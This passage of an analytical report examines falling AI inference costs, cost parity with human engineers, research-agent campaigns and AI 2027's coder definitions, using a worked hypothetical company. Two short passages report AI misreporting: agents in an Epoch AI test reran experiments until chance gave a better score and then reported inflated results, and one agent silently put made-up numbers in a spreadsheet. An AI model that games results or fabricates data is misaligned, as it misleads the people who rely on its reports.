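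Prices can fall much faster in individual cases. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites OpenAI's o3, which scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. That is a fall of about 80x a year, six times the average rate.

Other estimates vary widely. Benjamin Dichter's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (CatalystNeuro, 2026) found that a given level of skill cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price falls 5 to 10x a year. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices take 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. But Du groups models by market tier instead of skill, and an economy model from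 2026 can do far more than one from 2023. A company that always buys the current mid-tier model gets a better AI each year, but the price it pays falls only modestly.

The last column shows how long a 30-fold fall would take at each rate:

| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | Time to fall 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data since January 2024 | Price per token at a fixed score | 200x | 8 months |
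| Epoch AI, all data | Price per token at a fixed score | 50x | 10 months |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed score | 30x | 12 months |
| Roodman | Cost of reaching a fixed score | 13x | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed score | 5–10x | 18–25 months |
| Du | Price per token of economy models | 1.9x | 5.4 years |

### Price and production cost

These studies measure prices, which can fall just because sellers accept smaller profits. Epoch AI thought this might explain some of the falls in its data, but found no clear evidence for it.

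Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They looked only at open models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to production costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement in algorithmic efficiency of about 3x a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes this figure beside an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction per year. The first figure concerns the cost of running models and the second concerns the cost of training them, so the two rates don't independently confirm each other.

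The relevant rate depends on the definition. For human cost parity, a dollar saved on chips counts as much as a dollar saved through better algorithms. But cheaper chips don't enlarge the automated coder's (AC's) budget, which is 5% of a present-day company's compute. An AI that had the skill but needed 30 times that budget would have to become 30 times as efficient, which would take about three years if efficiency tripled each year.

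AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC) can use 5% of the compute the company has at the time. If efficiency improved 3x a year and the company's compute grew 4.5x, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the number of SC copies it could run would grow 13.5x a year. A 30-fold shortfall in copies would then last only about 16 months, because buying more chips would make up much of it.

The 3x figure may already be too low. It comes from 2025 data, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress has doubled in pace suggests that algorithms have been improving faster since then.

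### The cost of a task at the frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports each model's cost per task on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. In June, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task, the most of any model then available. Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task and scored four points higher, but was temporarily unavailable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a performance gain of only 5.7% for double the price per token.

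Fable 5.1 was more expensive again. By September 1, Artificial Analysis put its cost at $3.76 per task, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. It used about 1.7 times as many output tokens, but Anthropic had cut the price of rereading text the model had already processed from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which saved about $1.40 per task. Without the cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task, or 64% more than Fable 5.

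Much of the cost comes from the last small gain in performance. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons. The highest setting uses 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest and scores 66 instead of 58. Going from 65 to 66 raises the cost from $2.72 to $3.76. An evaluation that runs every model at its highest setting therefore overstates what AI would cost a company willing to accept slightly worse results.

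The rise didn't last. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 for about 40% of the cost, or roughly $1.50 per task. Token prices alone would have suggested that Astra was expensive, since its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate index of coding agents, Astra tied Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost because it used fewer tokens than any other agent. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly outscored Gemini 4 Carbon at a cost per task about 17% lower, according to Artificial Analysis.

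On these figures, the cost of a task at the frontier rose and fell during 2026 without a clear trend. But the figures cover only a few months, and because the index contains a fixed set of tasks, they don't measure how spending changes when people give a better model a longer job.

Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, describes mid-tier models that offer 90% of a flagship's capability for a sixth of the cost. Cheaper AI can still lead to larger total bills, because people find more uses for it. If the cost of each job fell 13-fold and a company gave its AIs 25 times as many jobs, it would spend almost twice as much. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring".

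Higher total spending on AI doesn't delay a milestone. Cost parity depends on the cost of each task, and the SC and AC definitions depend on what a company *could* do with 5% of its compute. A company might use 10% of its compute on AI workers because they are so useful, and still be able to replace its coders with 5%.

### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

An AI that does a ten-hour job for $100 is no more expensive, relative to a person, than one that does a one-hour job for $10. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore looked at an "hourly" cost, calculated by taking the cost of a task as long as the model's 50% time horizon and dividing it by the hours a person would need for the task. He argued that if this cost is rising, METR's time-horizon trend shows what is possible but increasingly not what is economical.

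Ord used a METR chart showing the time horizon each model reached at different levels of spending per task. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour at best, however long the task. As spending rises, the models' horizons grow quickly and then level off. On each curve, Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost, the "sweet spot", and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

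The lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to level off. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical uses of AI agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

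Ord acknowledged the weaknesses of this analysis. The chart covered only a few models, and METR appeared to have estimated OpenAI's costs from those of an earlier model, o1. Ord suspected the true costs were several times lower. Ord also did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would have been the most direct test.

A bigger problem is that the chart shows spending limits rather than actual spending. METR calculates a time horizon from results on tasks of many lengths, so when the limit is high enough for a model to complete some four-hour tasks, its horizon goes up, perhaps to an hour and a half. Dividing the budget for a four-hour task by an hour and a half makes the model look much more expensive than it is. GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length in METR's public data cost $1.29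 at market prices for tokens.

The same data show no rise in models' costs relative to people's. For successive frontier models, successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon have cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost. When spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap.

These numbers probably make the AIs look better than they are, because the AIs may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Counting failed runs also raises the cost, especially for OpenAI's early reasoning models. But 3% leaves a lot of room for error, and it is more informative than the chart Ord had because the data include newer models.

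Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain replied differently, arguing that high costs don't last. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million tokens on its low-effort setting. This doesn't contradict Ord, who was writing about the longest tasks that the newest models can do, but it limits how much Ord's conclusion matters. At Roodman's rate of 13x a year, an AI that costs ten times as much as a person would cost the same as the person in about 11 months.

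Low prices can't make up for much missing skill, though. An agent that is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task and has a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would, an eight-hour task takes 16 attempts on average and costs 48% as much as a person. On tasks longer than about ten hours, the agent costs more than a person. Making it ten times cheaper raises that limit to only about 17 hours, while doubling its horizon raises it to about 20.

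Even that assumes another attempt might work and that nobody has to spend time checking the failures. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no price cut would have helped with those.

### AI 2027's estimate of the gap

In their more detailed forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic made cost and speed a separate step on the way to a superhuman coder (SC). First, an AI learns to do the leading company's coding projects at the same cost and speed as people. It then has to become cheap and fast enough to meet the SC's 30-fold requirements. They and two forecasters from FutureSearch estimated how long the second step would take:

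| Forecaster | Median (months) | 80% interval (months) | Share of all steps after RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 | 1–48 | 16% |
| Jurkovic | 6 | 1–36 | 18% |
| FutureSearch | 13.5 | 4.5–36 | 18% |

The last column compares each median with the sum of that forecaster's medians for every step between saturating the RE-Bench tasks and reaching an SC. All the forecasters expected reaching the required skill to take much longer than meeting the cost and speed requirements. The estimates are in months of progress at the 2024 rate, so if AI progress were twice as fast by then, Lifland's 6.9 months would take about three and a half.

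Lifland started from Epoch AI's price trends and a comparison of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench, in which the cost of a given result fell about tenfold in four months. That would be 1,000x a year, although later data suggested that this improvement was unusually large. Lifland estimated that a 30-fold fall in cost would take 0.35 to 1.5 years, which is a rate of about 10,000x a year at the fast end and 10x at the slow end.

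The speed condition made the estimate more uncertain. Using a thirtieth as many tokens makes an agent both cheaper and 30 times faster, but a lower price per token doesn't necessarily make it any faster. In the examples behind Epoch AI's trends, a 30-fold fall in price came with only about a doubling of speed. Lifland expected the first SC to get cheaper mainly by using fewer tokens, but widened the range to between 0.1 and 4 years.

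The two lowest medians now look optimistic. A 30-fold fall in 6.9 months is about 370x a year, and Jurkovic's six months implies 900x, the top of Epoch AI's range. Jurkovic's examples suggested a rate closer to 10x. In one, DeepSeek R1 roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet half a year later for about a third of the cost. The FutureSearch forecasters' 13.5 months implies about 21x a year, much nearer to Roodman's 13x.

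The simpler forecast, which extrapolates METR's time horizons, uses 4 months for this step, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30 months. The agents METR had tested were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average, and about 5 times as fast. Measured in doublings, an AI that is 5 times cheaper is almost halfway to being 30 times cheaper, so Lifland and Jurkovic cut the 6.9 months roughly in half, to 4.

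This assumes that AIs will have a similar advantage when they can do projects that take people months. If Ord is right about hourly costs, the advantage would shrink or disappear as tasks got longer, and the adjustment would be a mistake. METR's cost data support the adjustment so far, but only for tasks much shorter than those an SC would have to do.

### The December 2025 correction

The correction was that Lifland should have reasoned about speed and copies instead of speed and cost.

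Suppose an agent does a day of an engineer's work in a day for $1,500, and its developer then cuts the tokens needed for the job to a thirtieth. The job now costs $50 and takes a thirtieth of a day, so the agent is 30 times cheaper per job and 30 times faster. But it can now do 30 jobs a day, so it still uses $1,500 worth of chip time a day, and a company that could afford one agent per engineer can still afford only one. To run 30 per engineer for the same money, the company needs the cost of each job to fall another 30-fold, to $1.67.

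The corrected method measures progress in parallel labor and squares the speed, so 30 copies at 30 times the speed count as 30 × 30² = 27,000 workers at the original speed.

The RE-Bench trend gives a tenfold reduction in tokens every four months. This makes each agent ten times as fast without adding any copies, so parallel labor grows by 10² = 100 times in four months, or 100³ = 1,000,000 times in a year. The time needed to reach 27,000 is

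log(27,000) / log(1,000,000) = 0.74 years.

For Epoch AI's trend, the method assumes that every nine months tokens become 30 times cheaper and each copy produces them twice as fast. The company can afford 30 times as many tokens, but each copy uses twice as many per second, so it can run only 15 times as many copies. Parallel labor grows by 15 × 2² = 60 times in nine months, which gives

log(27,000) / (12/9 × log(60)) = 1.87 years.

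The original estimate of 6.9 months becomes either 9 months or 22.

By the squaring rule, both calculations end with a workforce equivalent to 27,000 parallel workers, but neither workforce has the number of agents and the speed that the definition describes. After 0.74 years on the RE-Bench trend, the company has one agent per engineer, working 164 times as fast. After 1.87 years on Epoch AI's trend, it has about 850 agents per engineer, each 5.6 times as fast. To get an SC, the company would still have to trade speed for more agents in the first case, or agents for more speed in the second.

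Depending on the chips, the company might not be able to run 30 slower agents in place of one fast one. Thirty agents at 30 times the original speed do 900 times as much work as one agent at the original speed, while the single fast agent does only 164 times as much. If slowing the agents down didn't raise their total output, the company would need about a year on the RE-Bench trend to reach 900 times the original output, rather than 0.74 years.

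The squaring affects the estimates less than one might expect. Without it, the target would be 900 instead of 27,000, but speed gains would also count for less. The two estimates would be about 1.0 and 1.5 years.

How fast costs fall makes a bigger difference. If Roodman's 13x a year came entirely from using fewer tokens, agents would become 13 times as fast each year and parallel labor would grow 169-fold a year, so reaching 27,000 would take two years. If it came entirely from cheaper tokens at the same speed, parallel labor would grow only 13-fold a year, and reaching 27,000 would take four years. Research coding may get cheaper faster than exam questions, and AI may speed up the work of making AI cheaper. If neither happens, the step from human cost and speed to an SC would take longer than any of the 2025 medians.

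### Expensive first, or cheap from the start

All of these estimates start from an AI that costs as much as a person. The first AI with an SC's skills might cost 10 to 100 times as much, as Jurkovic expected, or it might cost far less.

On the expensive path, the AI's cost would take about 11 to 22 months to fall to human cost, at a rate of 13x a year. Adding the two to four years calculated above gives a total of roughly three to six years. Companies would have plenty of warning, because they would have an AI that could do the work long before they could afford to use it widely.

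The path is much shorter if the first AI with the skill is cheap. Suppose it costs 3% of what a person does, the same as recent models on METR's tasks. A company that spent as much on agents as on its engineers' pay could then get 33 times as much work done as the engineers do. An SC requires 900 times as much, so costs would have to fall another 27-fold, which takes about 15 months. If 5% of the company's compute costs five times as much as its engineers, as in the earlier example of Anthropic with 1,000 coders, costs would have to fall only about fivefold, which takes eight months. The agents would still have to work at 30 times human speed.

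Evidence from 2025 and 2026 favors the scenario in which AI remains cheaper than human labor. If recent models cost 3% of what people do, their cost relative to human pay would have to double five times to reach parity. Fable 5 and 5.1 each cost more per task than the model before, but these increases were much smaller than five doublings, and Astra reversed them within days. Developers also have reasons to avoid models with very high running costs. They need to sell their models to many customers, and training with reinforcement learning requires running a model a huge number of times.

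One reason to doubt these studies is that public price data cover only the models that companies chose to sell. If a company had built a system that could replace its best engineers at $10,000 a day, it might use that system only internally, and none of these studies would include it.

An SC must also be able to do *every* coding task, and the last ones may need far more reasoning or many parallel attempts. Estimates of how many agents will exist depend heavily on how expensive each agent is to run. Stewart's figure of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. A company might be able to run a huge workforce of cheap agents for routine programming, but only a few hundred of the expensive ones it needs for the hardest problems.

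AI could therefore follow both paths at once, with most coding cheap from the start and the hardest coding expensive at first. A cost condition would then delay the SC and AC only until the price of the hardest tasks fell, and the company would already be getting most of the benefit of automated coding in the meantime.

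## What AI agents doing research have cost

Token prices and benchmark costs cover only running the AI, but a research project also needs compute for its experiments. In several AI-run projects with published costs, the experiments cost much more than the agents, so even free agents wouldn't have made the research much cheaper.

### Athanor: $1,074 for the agents, $10,800 for the GPUs

The most detailed accounts come from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*. They gave four agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a small "base" model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The agents had to improve the model through further training, called post-training. Each agent had a server with eight GPUs. They could use public data but no other AI models, and people gave them no research advice.

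The agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours. Alibaba, which developed the base model, had also post-trained it, and that version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's scored 47.9. Alibaba's versions that reason before answering did better than both of these models.

The agents' jobs used 3,086 GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues price each GPU-hour at $3.49, the median rental price, which comes to about $10,800. The agents' inference cost $1,074 at list prices, or 9% of the $11,800 total. Inference for each agent cost about $2.60 an hour, while its eight GPUs cost $28 an hour.

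The agents cost little largely because they spent only 3.6% of the session time reasoning. They spent 87% of it waiting for jobs to finish, which uses no tokens. An agent's typical turn took four seconds, while a typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. Making the agents 30 times as fast would hardly have shortened the campaign, because GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time.

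The cost also depends on how good a result the company wants. The model's score reached about 50 after $1,100 of spending and about 60 after $2,400. The last six points cost about $8,000.

The $11,800 excludes the cost of the people who built the software and kept the servers running. Zhou and colleagues had improved that software after earlier campaigns so that the agents could spend their time on research instead of dealing with broken infrastructure. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for that work too.

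METR (2026) found a similar split when it gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. This share was high partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to four GPU servers, and they ran many experiments, probably more than they needed.

### Missing token bills

Other projects report their experiments more carefully than their inference. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a ten-week project in which a single agent designed a neural network for recognizing images. The agent ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. At Athanor's price per GPU-hour, that would cost $8,400, though some of the chips were older and presumably cheaper.

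Safdar and Saadeldin's resource table lists jobs and GPU-hours but not tokens. They don't claim that the agent is a general substitute for human researchers, and we can't tell from these figures whether it was cheaper than one. About 80% of its accuracy gain on a small image benchmark came from one early idea, so it did most of its computing after the biggest improvement.

In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to study how molecules on the surface of a copper-zinc alloy affect which metal collects there, which matters for making methanol. The project used about 970 GPU-hours, mostly for physics simulations. Fei and colleagues estimate that running the language models cost at most tens of dollars, which is probably too low, and conclude that the simulations cost far more.

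The researchers had no complete record of the tokens used and paid for some models by monthly subscription, so they estimated the cost from the prices of single calls, the most expensive of which was about $0.006. They allowed for hundreds of checks and some discussions, literature searches and writing, but their list doesn't mention the main research agent, which took about 10,000 turns.

Athanor provides a rough check. Its agents made 8,243 calls to the model, at an average of 13 cents each. At that price, 10,000 turns would cost $1,300, compared with about $3,400 for 970 GPU-hours at $3.49 per hour. Inference would be more than a quarter of the total instead of about 1%. The simulations probably did cost more than the models, but not necessarily by as much as Fei and colleagues suggest.

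The reported costs also leave out human labor. People stepped in 16 times during the alloy project to approve decisions, change its direction or fix technical problems. Fei and colleagues' collaborators think an experienced researcher would have needed one to two months for a project that took the agents about two weeks. This informal estimate compares only time, not cost.

### When the agents cost more than the experiments

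When experiments are small, inference can cost more than running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results, which is one part of research taste. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes an experiment, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. The first model then reads the report and decides what to try next. Each run can use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

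Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding model and the same limits as the AIs. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how efficiently a model and the expert use experiment compute. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to get a result that the model gets in 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x). The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

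An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay at $119 an hour. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 40 GPU-hours cost $100. The other $182 or so, nearly two thirds of the total, went on inference tokens.

The comparison with experts may understate how cheap the AI was. The human standard is the best of three attempts on average, and three attempts would cost about $27,000. Opus 5.5's multiplier is an average over all its runs rather than its best one.

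However, these tasks suit AI because they have clear scores and give quick feedback, unlike much research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The experts the model was compared with could also see their scores.

Token bills also depend on how well the developers set up the agents. In an early test, a small change that let the model reuse more of the text it had already processed cut token costs to about a fifth without affecting its results. When Opus 4.8 did both the research and the coding, tokens cost $101 per run, compared with $190 when the work was split, and the results were about equally good. An AI could therefore fail a cost condition because of poor engineering around the model.

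A company can also spend more on inference to save on experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised the total cost of a run by 53%. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

At this scale the extra thinking wasn't worth the money. An AI that is 1.38 times as efficient saves about $28 of a $100 GPU bill, and the thinking probably cost more than $100. But if the experiments cost $10,000, the same efficiency gain would save about $2,800. A company with expensive experiments should probably let its agents think longer, even though this makes them look worse on a test that counts only the cost of AI labor.

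### Cheap attempts that fail

The cost of an attempt is a poor guide to the cost of a result if many attempts fail. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with freelancers on 16 tasks involving data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. These tasks need hardly any compute for experiments, so nearly all of the cost is labor.

The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The OpenHands agent cost $2.39 per task (90.4% less) when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.94 (96.2% less) when it ran on GPT-4o. On tasks that both humans and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time.

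The time comparison leaves out the agents' failures, although their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the humans'. Excluding failures makes the agents look better because it selects the tasks they are good at, and because someone still has to do the tasks they failed. With failures included, the time saved per attempt is almost the same, at 88.6%, but only because the agents failed quickly.

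The cost figures include failed tasks, but they treat a failed attempt as being as useful as a successful one. If an agent costing $2.39 per task gets eight of the 16 tasks right, a freelancer has to do the other eight. With $5 for checking each of the agent's results, the total is about $317, compared with $397 for giving all 16 tasks to freelancers. The saving is 20%, even though the agent is 90% cheaper per task than a freelancer.

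Checking can be slow because failures aren't always obvious. One agent that couldn't read some scanned bills put made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without warning. Freelancers who used AI to automate whole tasks were 17.7% slower than those who worked without AI, partly because they had to check and correct the results. Wang and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models succeed more often, so the savings on this kind of work are probably larger now.

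Failures are a bigger problem in research that requires new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test that Epoch AI published in October. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method, and compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

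Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then reported inflated results. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully check all the research such an AI produced.

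They put the spending at thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. At Athanor's hourly price, 3,000 GPU-hours would cost about $10,500, almost as much as the whole Athanor campaign. Both projects were about post-training, but Athanor's agents could succeed by combining known methods, while Epoch AI asked for a new method. Nothing suggests that spending seven times as much would have achieved the rest of the human method's gain, so the test doesn't give a meaningful price for AI-made inventions.

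METR's "expenditure horizon", a measure that takes partial success into account, is the budget at which a human and an AI would make equal progress. The AI gets further on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. METR estimates that each 1% improvement on NanoGPT takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. After runs that cost more than $10,000, METR estimated the agents' horizons at $0 to $3,000.

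An agent with a $3,000 horizon is a better choice than a human for a company with $1,000 to spend but a worse choice for one with $10,000, because the agent soon runs out of improvements it can find while the human keeps making progress. So whether an AI has reached human cost parity can depend on how much progress the company wants to buy, and a definition that requires parity should specify that amount.

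These horizons are uncertain because the human estimate relies on interviews with two contributors and on an AI's judgment of how much work went into past improvements. That estimate also covers only labor, while the agents' costs include experiments, which makes the agents look worse. The differences between models are still informative. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

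### Cheap labor in an expensive project

AI agents can meet a condition on labor cost while experiments remain the main expense. Zhou and colleagues had no human team to compare with Athanor's agents, but suppose four engineers at $1,500 a day each had needed five days and the same GPUs. Their pay would have been $30,000, about 28 times the agents' inference bill, but the whole project would have cost $40,800 instead of $11,800, only about 3.5 times as much. If the experiments had cost $1 million, replacing the engineers with agents would have made the project less than 3% cheaper.

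Most versions of human cost parity have this gap, and so do the 5% budgets for the superhuman coder and the automated coder. Google DeepMind's "all-inclusive costs" might be an exception.

When experiments are the main expense, good research taste can save more money than cheap tokens. Athanor's agents ran on Opus 5.5, which scored 2.3x on TasteVal. If that multiplier applied to Athanor, which nobody has shown, an expert would have needed about $25,000 of GPU time to get the result the agents got with $10,800. The $14,000 difference would be 13 times the cost of the agents' inference.

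All these projects are tiny compared with the research at a leading AI company. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied Athanor's 3,086 GPU-hours in about six seconds. METR notes that testing how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model can cost millions of dollars in training compute. For experiments like that, the agents' share of the cost could be far below Athanor's 9%.

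Companies also use agents for work that needs few experiments, such as maintaining software, which raises the share. OpenAI's figure for the median researcher is $600 a day in tokens. At that rate, 1,000 researchers (a number assumed for illustration) working 250 days a year would use roughly $150 million in tokens. That is 3% of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, though a few very heavy users could make the actual total much larger.

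## One hypothetical company judged by each definition

Applying every definition to the same imaginary company shows how much their conditions differ. The forecasters supplied neither the company's numbers nor the formula used to judge it. The company has 1,000 engineers, who each work 2,000 hours a year and cost $500 an hour, including stock and benefits. That is $1 million a year per engineer, or $1 billion for the whole staff. The company also spends $10 billion a year on compute.

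The company has an AI that codes as well as its best engineer. For simplicity, all the engineers are equally productive, and the AI agents work the same hours as people. An engineer-hour is the work an engineer does in an hour, however long the AI takes to do it. Whether the AI meets each condition then depends mostly on its cost per engineer-hour.

### The formula

Suppose a definition requires *N* copies per engineer, each with task speed *s*, running on a share *b* of the company's compute. The ratio of the company's compute spending to its wage bill, *R*, is 10.

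The copies do *N* × *s* times as much work as the staff. The money available to run them is *b* × *R* times the wage bill. Dividing the money by the work gives the most that AI labor can cost, as a fraction of what human labor costs for the same work:

*bR*/(*Ns*)

An automated coder (AC) only has to match the staff's output, so *N* × *s* is 1. With 5% of compute, *b* × *R* = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The AI can therefore cost up to half as much as the engineers, or $250 per engineer-hour.

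A superhuman coder (SC) has the same budget, but 30 copies at 30 times the speed do 900 times as much work. The limit is therefore 0.5/900, or 1/1,800, of the human cost, about $0.28. Human cost parity allows the AI to cost as much as the engineers, so it doesn't need the formula.

| Condition | Work required, compared with the staff | Most the company can spend per year | Limit per engineer-hour |
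|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "within a factor of 5" | Same | $5 billion | $2,500 |
| Human cost parity | Any amount | No fixed sum | $500 |
| AC | Same | $500 million | $250 |
| SC | 900 times as much | $500 million | $0.28 |

An AI that cost $300 per engineer-hour would be cheaper than the engineers but too expensive to be an AC. At $1,500, it would meet only Anthropic's condition. Recent models' successful runs on METR's tasks have cost about 3% of what people would cost. At this company, 3% would be $15 per engineer-hour, which is well under the limit for an AC but 54 times the limit for an SC.

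The engineers' pay affects the parity limit but not the AC and SC limits. If their pay doubled to $1,000 an hour, *R* would fall to 5 and an AC could cost a quarter as much as an engineer, so its limit would still be $250 an hour. If the company instead had 2,000 engineers at the original pay, the parity limit would stay at $500, but the AC limit would fall to $125 because the same chips would have to do twice as much work.

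### Thirty times cheaper is not enough

Lifland and Jurkovic sometimes describe the SC as 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best humans. An AI 30 times cheaper than this company's engineers would cost $16.67 per engineer-hour. The company's staff works 2 million hours a year, so an SC workforce would have to do 1.8 billion engineer-hours a year. At $16.67 each, those hours would cost $30 billion, which is three times the company's entire compute budget and 60 times the 5% that the definition allows.

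"30 times cheaper" and the full definition set the same limit only when *bR*/900 equals 1/30. With *b* at 5%, compute spending would have to be 600 times the wage bill. Even at OpenBrain, the company in AI 2027, the $100 billion of compute spending would be only about 160 times the wage bill if its nearly 1,700 researchers cost $375,000 a year each.

If the company runs its agents day and night, the SC limit falls further, to about $0.06 per engineer-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, about 4.4 times as many as a person works, so the agents would do about 3,900 times as much work as the staff.

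This may be the better reading of the definition. If the agents worked only office hours and spent the whole $500 million, they would use 22% of the company's chips during those hours. If they never used more than 5% of the chips, the company could spend about $57,000 an hour on 30,000 agents, or $1.90 an hour per agent. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that pays for about three quarters of an H100. Dean's projection for early 2027 works out to about 1.3 H100-equivalents per running copy.

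Longer hours don't change the AC limit. Agents that worked at night could match the staff with fewer copies, but each engineer-hour of their work could still cost $250.

Copies and speed are also interchangeable in the formula, but faster copies usually use chips less efficiently. On Dean's hypothetical chips, copies that run 30 times as fast produce about a fifteenth as many total tokens. If an AI works at human speed in the slow setting and at 30 times human speed in the fast one, each engineer-hour costs about 15 times as much in the fast setting. An AI that just met the $0.28 limit in the fast setting would therefore cost about $0.02 in the slow one. A company testing for an AC could use the slow setting.

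Real engineers also differ in productivity, which makes the SC condition stricter. If the best engineer did three times as much work as the average one, an SC workforce would have to do 2,700 times the staff's work, and the SC limit would be $0.09 per hour of an average engineer's work. The AC limit would still be $250, because an AC has to match the staff as it is.

### From AC to SC

With the original assumptions, an AI that only just met the AC limit would have to become 900 times cheaper per engineer-hour to meet the SC limit. The time this takes depends on how fast costs fall:

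- at 10x a year, log(900)/log(10) = 3.0 years
- at 50x a year, log(900)/log(50) = 1.7 years

The company's agents would also need to reach 30 times human speed in that time. The corrected AI 2027 forecast instead uses a 27,000-fold increase because it weights speed more heavily than the volume of work.

The FutureSearch forecasters who contributed to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast also estimated how long a 900-fold fall from human cost would take, and got about three years at 10x a year. They thought this was too conservative, since an AI that cost as much as a person might already be five times as fast. It would then need to become only six times faster and 30 times cheaper, a 180-fold improvement. They estimated that this would take about 29 months, although at 10x a year it works out to 27.

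If an AI starts out costing as much as the human engineers, a 900-fold fall in its cost is the right amount only if 5% of the company's compute costs the same as its staff. The company would then have to spend 20 times its wage bill on compute. The imaginary company spends only 10 times its wage bill, so the AI would have to become 1,800 times cheaper, which would take about 3.3 years if costs fell 10x a year.

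A cost of $15 per engineer-hour would have to fall only 54-fold, which would take about 21 months at 10x a year or 12 months at 50x.

### The same AI at a growing company

A condition set as a percentage of compute becomes easier to meet as compute grows relative to staff, even if the AI doesn't change at all. Dean projects that the leading AI company's compute spending will grow from $5.4 billion in 2024 to $30 billion in 2026. If the imaginary company spent the same amounts and kept its 1,000 engineers, its limits would change as follows:

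| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $5.4 billion | $12.5 billion | $30 billion |
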